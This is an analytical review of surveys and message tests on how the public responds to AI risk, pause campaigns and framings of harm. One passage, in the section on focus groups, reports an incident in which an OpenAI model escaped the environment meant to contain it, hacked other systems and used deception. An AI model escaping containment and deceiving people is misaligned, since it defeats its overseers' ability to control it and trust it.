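RP chose the questions after seeing the results. It used only comparisons with statistically significant differences, so that each question would have a clear answer, and avoided near-duplicates. Clear differences should be easier to predict than marginal ones, which makes the bettors' record look worse. But the six questions were picked from a much larger number of possible comparisons and may not be typical. RP says that writing the questions in advance would be a stronger test.

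Getting two out of six right is also weaker evidence against the bettors than it seems. They were never very confident. If their probabilities had been accurate, they would have been right about four times on average, with about a 9% chance of getting two or fewer right if the questions were independent. The questions weren't independent, because all four mistakes came from the same British survey. Three of them could be due to a single misjudgement, that the British would prefer ideas about giving and altruism to talk of catastrophe.

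The markets give advocates a reason to distrust their instincts about which causes the public will like. On both questions about AI safety, bettors underestimated its appeal. But RP didn't ask anyone to predict which description of AI risk would do better, so the markets can't show whether advocates are good at describing it.

### Present harms and catastrophe

People who work on AI often disagree about whether to focus on harms such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy or on possible catastrophes, and some in each camp have disparaged the other's work. The 2025 wave of Pulse gives some idea of whether the public sees the two concerns as competing. Rethink Priorities asked 2,818 US adults to rate their agreement with statements about AI from −3 to +3.

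| Statement, in brief | Average |
|---|---|
| Ethics: bias, privacy and similar issues are a concern | 1.4 |
| AI poses significant danger | 1.2 |
| Ethics over speculation: such issues deserve more focus than speculative harms | 1.0 |
| Acceleration: speed up AI to gain its benefits rather than focus on risks | −0.3 |

RP randomly assigned each respondent to see one of the two ethics statements. Agreement was about 0.4 points lower when the statement also ranked ethical issues above speculative harms. Because assignment was random, this gap is evidence that the wording affected agreement, and with about 1,400 people in each group, it is too large to attribute to chance.

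This small change of wording reverses the order of the public's concerns, with ethics scoring below danger when the comparison is included and above danger when it is left out. In 2024 Rethink Priorities used only the version with the comparison and reported that people agreed most strongly with the danger statement. An advocate could cite the first wave to argue that Americans care most about catastrophe, or the second to argue that they care most about bias and privacy, although answers to the repeated statements hardly changed between waves.

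RP thinks the public worries about both. In 2024, people who agreed more with the danger statement also tended to agree more with putting ethics over speculation (a correlation of .49), even though the second statement seems to play down the first. In 2025, the correlation with danger was higher for the ethics statement without the comparison. These correlations are unlikely to come mainly from some people's habit of agreeing with almost any survey statement, because people who agreed with the danger statement tended to disagree with acceleration (−.34 in 2024).

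People can worry about both bias and catastrophe and still put one first. An average of 1.0 means the public, on the whole, agreed with focusing on ethical issues over speculative harms. The score may also be lower because a statement that makes two claims gives people more to disagree with. Responses to the split wording are good evidence that concern about bias doesn't crowd out concern about catastrophe, but they can't show how people would divide money or political attention between the two.

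The danger statement has a similar problem. Rethink Priorities summarises the 2024 version as the view that AI could endanger humanity and requires "research, oversight, regulation, or even a pause". Someone who wants more research but opposes a pause could agree with this statement. The score of 1.2 therefore shows that people accept a broad case for caution, but not that they support a pause.

### The missing test of arguments for a pause

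RP does not seem to have published another test of how to describe AI risk since the split wording in Pulse, or any test that varies the arguments for a pause. Researchers could test these arguments by giving random groups different ones, such as the risk of extinction, the loss of jobs or the need for time to write rules, and giving one group none. Everyone would then answer the same question about a pause.

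Money is part of the reason. Moss explained this on *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, the Manifund page where Rethink Priorities raised funds for the pilots. Organisations pay for tests of their own adverts, but no single organisation pays for broader studies, because they are partly useful to many. In late 2025 RP was still looking for $25,000 to $100,000 for more work on framing effective altruism and the reduction of catastrophic risks.

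After the tagline study, Moss wrote on Manifund that the next studies would "likely focus more explicitly on AI vs general EA framings". RP does not appear to have published them. Such studies would help someone decide whether to present a project as AI safety or as effective altruism, but not how to argue for a pause. Advocates have to look to other groups for public evidence on the arguments themselves. For example, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that existential risk was the weakest theme in their message test.

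## How advocates have used the results, and what later message tests found

After their April 2023 poll, Elsey and Moss expected the American public to be "broadly receptive" to efforts to reduce AI risk, but saw little mass appeal for more extreme stances. People who cite the poll have emphasised the first point more than the second.

### Who has cited the polls

RP publicised the results in a press release on 28 September 2023, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*. The full headline adds that Americans support regulation "believing that AI risk mitigation is a global priority". This combines two polls of different people, neither of which showed that one view was the reason for the other. The release also reports that 70% think AI should be regulated, without mentioning that the question was about an agency like the FDA.

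The rest of the release is more balanced. Rethink Priorities included findings that suit campaigners less well, such as the low level of daily worry, but left out the warning about extreme stances. One figure also looks wrong. The release gives 7.9% as the share of disagreeing respondents who thought AI was not yet a threat, but the study found 21.6%. About 8% gave both that reason and the reason that other priorities mattered more, so Rethink Priorities may have copied the wrong number.

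Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, cited RP in a 2023 essay on why the AI safety movement should appeal to the public. She called the public "shockingly supportive" of pausing AI, gave YouGov's result as 58–61%, and added that RP had replicated the poll and got 51%. RP had changed the wording, however, so its poll was not an exact replication.

The bigger problem is that the polls asked about a temporary pause on some kinds of AI development, whereas Elmore proposes a global moratorium on the most advanced models, lasting until it is safe to continue. Many people might accept a short pause but reject such a moratorium, so the polls don't show majority support for her policy. They are, however, a small part of her case, which relies more on historical campaigns such as those against slavery and for women's suffrage.

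In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson uses the April poll to argue for a mass movement. He repeats that the public is likely to be "broadly receptive", but the passage doesn't mention extreme stances. RP found that 22% of adults think extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years, yet fewer than 10% worry about AI a lot. Wilson argues that at least 22% should worry that much. He thinks people haven't understood what the danger implies, and that outreach can fix this.

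The same numbers could support the opposite conclusion. If many people already think extinction is fairly likely and still don't worry, persuading others of the danger may not make them worry either. Elsey and Moss found that worry was more closely associated with general expectations of harm than with belief in extinction, which gives this reading some support.

### From support to a campaign

A campaign for a pause can succeed only if some supporters care enough to act, politicians notice, and enough support remains after people hear the other side's arguments. A poll finding that 60% of adults support a pause would not measure any of these. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when few people see an issue as important, political elites and institutions shape policy more than public opinion does.

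PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction risk from AI, held its biggest protest so far in London in February 2026, with about 300 people attending. At around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison isn't fair, because signing is easier than marching and a town can stop a building more easily than a country can stop an industry, but 300 is still a small turnout for a cause that does well in polls.

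Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, compares the pause movement with people who oppose new housing near their homes. Those opponents rarely describe themselves that way. They can hold up construction by asking for affordable homes or protection for wildlife, which are hard to argue against. Clare wants AI campaigners to make similarly reasonable demands, such as requiring companies to prove that an unusually large model is safe before releasing it.

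A researcher from Rethink Priorities replied that its results suggested regulation was easier to advocate for than a pause, though perhaps by less than people think. Only the pause question offered a neutral option. Among people who took a side, 77% supported regulation and 67% supported a pause, a gap of 10 points instead of 19. The details of either proposal could easily change that.

Other readers thought Clare had the politics backwards. One argued that the climate group Extinction Rebellion, by demanding net-zero emissions in Britain by 2025, helped bring the more moderate 2050 target into the mainstream. Another noted that successful opponents of earlier technologies often opposed them outright. A third questioned how different Clare's proposal was from a pause if nobody knows how to prove that an advanced model is safe.

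Elmore argues that "pause" is short and hard to misinterpret, whereas "regulate AI" could mean almost anything, including rules that suit the companies. She also thinks that demanding a pause makes other safety rules look moderate. She concedes that the slogan could become partisan, and imagines Donald Trump adopting it and his opponents turning against it overnight. Another critic in the 2023 debate worried that public pressure would lead AI companies to put their effort into looking good rather than doing good.

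The dispute resumed in 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" and warns that such a ban would crash the AI market. A reply, *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, objects that he treats a pause as swapping the current course of AI development for a random one, which would be a bad bet if things are going better than average. The reply argues that a pause is meant to buy time to improve the odds, and that people propose one because they find milder measures like Leicht's inadequate.

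This answers an objection to a pause as policy more than an objection to it as political strategy, because a pause could be the only adequate measure and still lose votes. The claim that radical demands help moderate ones can at least be tested. Researchers could show a random half of participants a demand for a pause, then ask all of them about safety rules.

### Do arguments change minds?

Wilson also ran a pilot study of 100 people in the United States, 20 of them friends and family and 80 from Prolific. Each person read one of four texts: one about experts' concerns, one about AI's tendency to take goals literally, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. The survey took about three minutes, including the reading. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% said they were more supportive of regulation.

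Wilson concludes that people's views are "highly tractable", but the study's design makes that conclusion unreliable. It had no control group, and he asked people whether the text had changed their minds instead of measuring their views before and after they read it. The answer options included three degrees of "more concerned" and only one "less concerned", so respondents could easily guess which answer he hoped for. The story about losing control scored highest, but with 25 readers per text, chance could easily have produced the differences, as Wilson acknowledges.

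AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, found much smaller effects in 2024. Across four rounds, it asked about 570 Americans to estimate the probability that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempowered. Each person then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments and ran a main round of 500 people, in which 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If the people who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap as large as the one between 20% and 15% would appear roughly one time in 15, so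 this small effect is uncertain.

The difference between the rounds suggests that opposing arguments matter a lot, though people weren't randomly assigned to see them. That is bad news for most campaigns, since they should expect opposition.

One of the eleven arguments AI Impacts tested was a dummy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute substantially to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising estimates of the danger. They may have meant that it was a good argument for what it claimed. Either way, the fact that people rate a message as compelling doesn't show that it has persuaded anyone of the risk.

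The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising readers' estimates of the risk. This is only weak evidence against quoting famous scientists, as some advocates do, because the text seems to have put experts' estimates at around 5%. Many readers had started higher, so the text gave them a reason to lower their estimates.

### Which harms move people to act?

The October 2025 test by Trippenbach and colleagues compared harms instead of arguments. They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans to find which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Jobs ranked first overall, children second and existential risk last. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk ranked no higher than fourth.

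A forced choice like this can only rank the 18 messages against each other. Even the one that came last might have made people keener to act. The test had no comparison group that saw no message, so it can't show whether any message worked, or that talk of extinction puts people off.

Three messages are also too few to represent a theme reliably. One message about mental health, in which someone describes AI as a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", lowered that theme's average from zero to well below zero. A clumsy message about extinction could lower its theme's average in the same way. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, which suggests that people don't reject every warning of catastrophe.

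Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk was a weak message because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to connect with dangers outside their own experience. The test didn't measure any of these possible causes. They also note that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until news in August 2025 about suicides linked to AI chatbots. The searches are evidence of real behaviour, but they don't show that people would campaign on the issue.

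Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, planned to measure action more directly. Its funding appeal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who act. The group planned to assign about 1,600 people in each of two countries to one of eight conditions and see whether they would sign a petition or join a campaign.

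The resulting trial, in March 2026, had 3,467 British participants. Social Change Lab pre-registered it, recording its plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers scored each harm by how willing people were to act after reading about it. Environmental harms scored highest, at 100, and human extinction lowest, at 14. These scores rank the harms, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act.

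More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, and signatures are a much better measure of action than stated intentions. That figure combines participants who read about different harms, so it doesn't show that environmental messages led to more signatures than extinction messages. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but the trial randomised only what people read, so it doesn't establish that anger caused them to act. People who are already inclined to protest may also anger more easily.

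### What focus groups added

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they react to a message as they hear it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in the first round participants supported six policies, including a "kill switch" for AI and compulsory reporting of incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

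The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to make catastrophe seem plausible. This worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. The second script replaced the warnings with a real event, the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and used deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

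Engagious credits the story with a sizeable persuasive effect. This is plausible and fits RP's 2023 finding that many people dismissed the risk because AI wasn't dangerous yet, an objection that a real incident answers better than a prediction does. But the second script also acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Engagious did not randomly assign participants to scripts or report how many took part, so its result is more a good idea for an experiment than a finding to rely on.

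Messages in favour of AI also seem to work better when they are concrete. In a randomised test on 2,004 British adults, Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) found that a modest promise of shorter waiting times in the National Health Service beat dramatic visions of AI transforming society. Engagious similarly found that participants disbelieved miraculous claims about health and the economy. So extinction messages may be weak less because they are about extinction than because people respond poorly to any sweeping claim about the future.

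### Who ran the tests

Most of these groups had a stake in the results. Wilson wanted to show that outreach works. Trippenbach's co-authors came from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and their paper argues for building a public movement around everyday harms. Social Change Lab planned to advise AI campaigners, and its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, which is relevant because environmental harms came top. Engagious doesn't name a client, and Teneo is a consultancy whose report is subtitled *Winning the AI Argument in the UK*.

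Having a stake in a result doesn't necessarily make it false. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want those warnings to fail. The more likely problem is that message writers could unintentionally write better messages for the themes they favour. Having people with different views write the messages for each theme would reduce that risk.

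### Why the rankings differ

The two largest comparisons of harms agree about extinction but not about much else.

| Harm | Trippenbach and colleagues: most compelling, US | Social Change Lab: willingness to act, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | First of six | 58 |
| Children or relationships | Second of six (children) | 38 (relationships) |
| Extinction | Last of six | 14 |

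The choice of outcome probably explains part of the difference between these results, but the countries, designs and messages also differ. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore be judged the most compelling and still lead to few letters to politicians.

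Suppose, for example, that 100 people read about extinction and another 100 read about a data centre planned nearby. The first message makes 40 people more concerned, but only 2 sign a petition because the rest can't see what signing would achieve. The second makes 25 people more concerned, and 10 sign. Which message does better then depends on whether a test measures concern or action, and both results are correct.

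Support for a policy can change independently of worry about catastrophe. Engagious' participants backed safety rules without that worry, so a message that raised it might have added little support. Liking for a movement, which RP's framing pilot measured, can also change independently. Campaigners should therefore measure the outcome they want, such as support for a bill or the number of people who volunteer.

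A message that ranks last with the public may still work on legislators who have time to hear the full argument. ControlAI, a campaign group with a team of three, used warnings of catastrophe to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures.

### Testing messages honestly

Rethink Priorities holds that testing messages should not mean disguising one's beliefs. Someone who worries about both jobs and extinction can honestly begin with jobs. A campaign that talks only about jobs when its organisers care only about extinction is harder to defend, and people who discover the real aim later have good reason to stop trusting it. Clare comes uncomfortably close to recommending such a campaign in the comparison with opponents of housing.

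Engagious' script avoids this problem. It begins with present harms, moves on to the Hugging Face incident and then states the catastrophic risks openly before asking for regulation. There is also some evidence that campaigners don't have to choose between present harms and catastrophic risks. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about more immediate harms.
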